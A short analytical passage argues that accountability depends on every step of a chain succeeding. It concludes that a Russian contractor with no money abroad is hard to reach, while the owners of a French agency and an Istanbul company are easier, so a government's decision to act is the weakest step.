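The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so doing well at one step can't make up for almost always failing at another. The last step almost always fails against a Russian contractor who keeps no money abroad and never travels to the West, however good the investigators are. The owners of the French agency and the Istanbul company are easier to reach, so the step most likely to fail is a government's decision to act.
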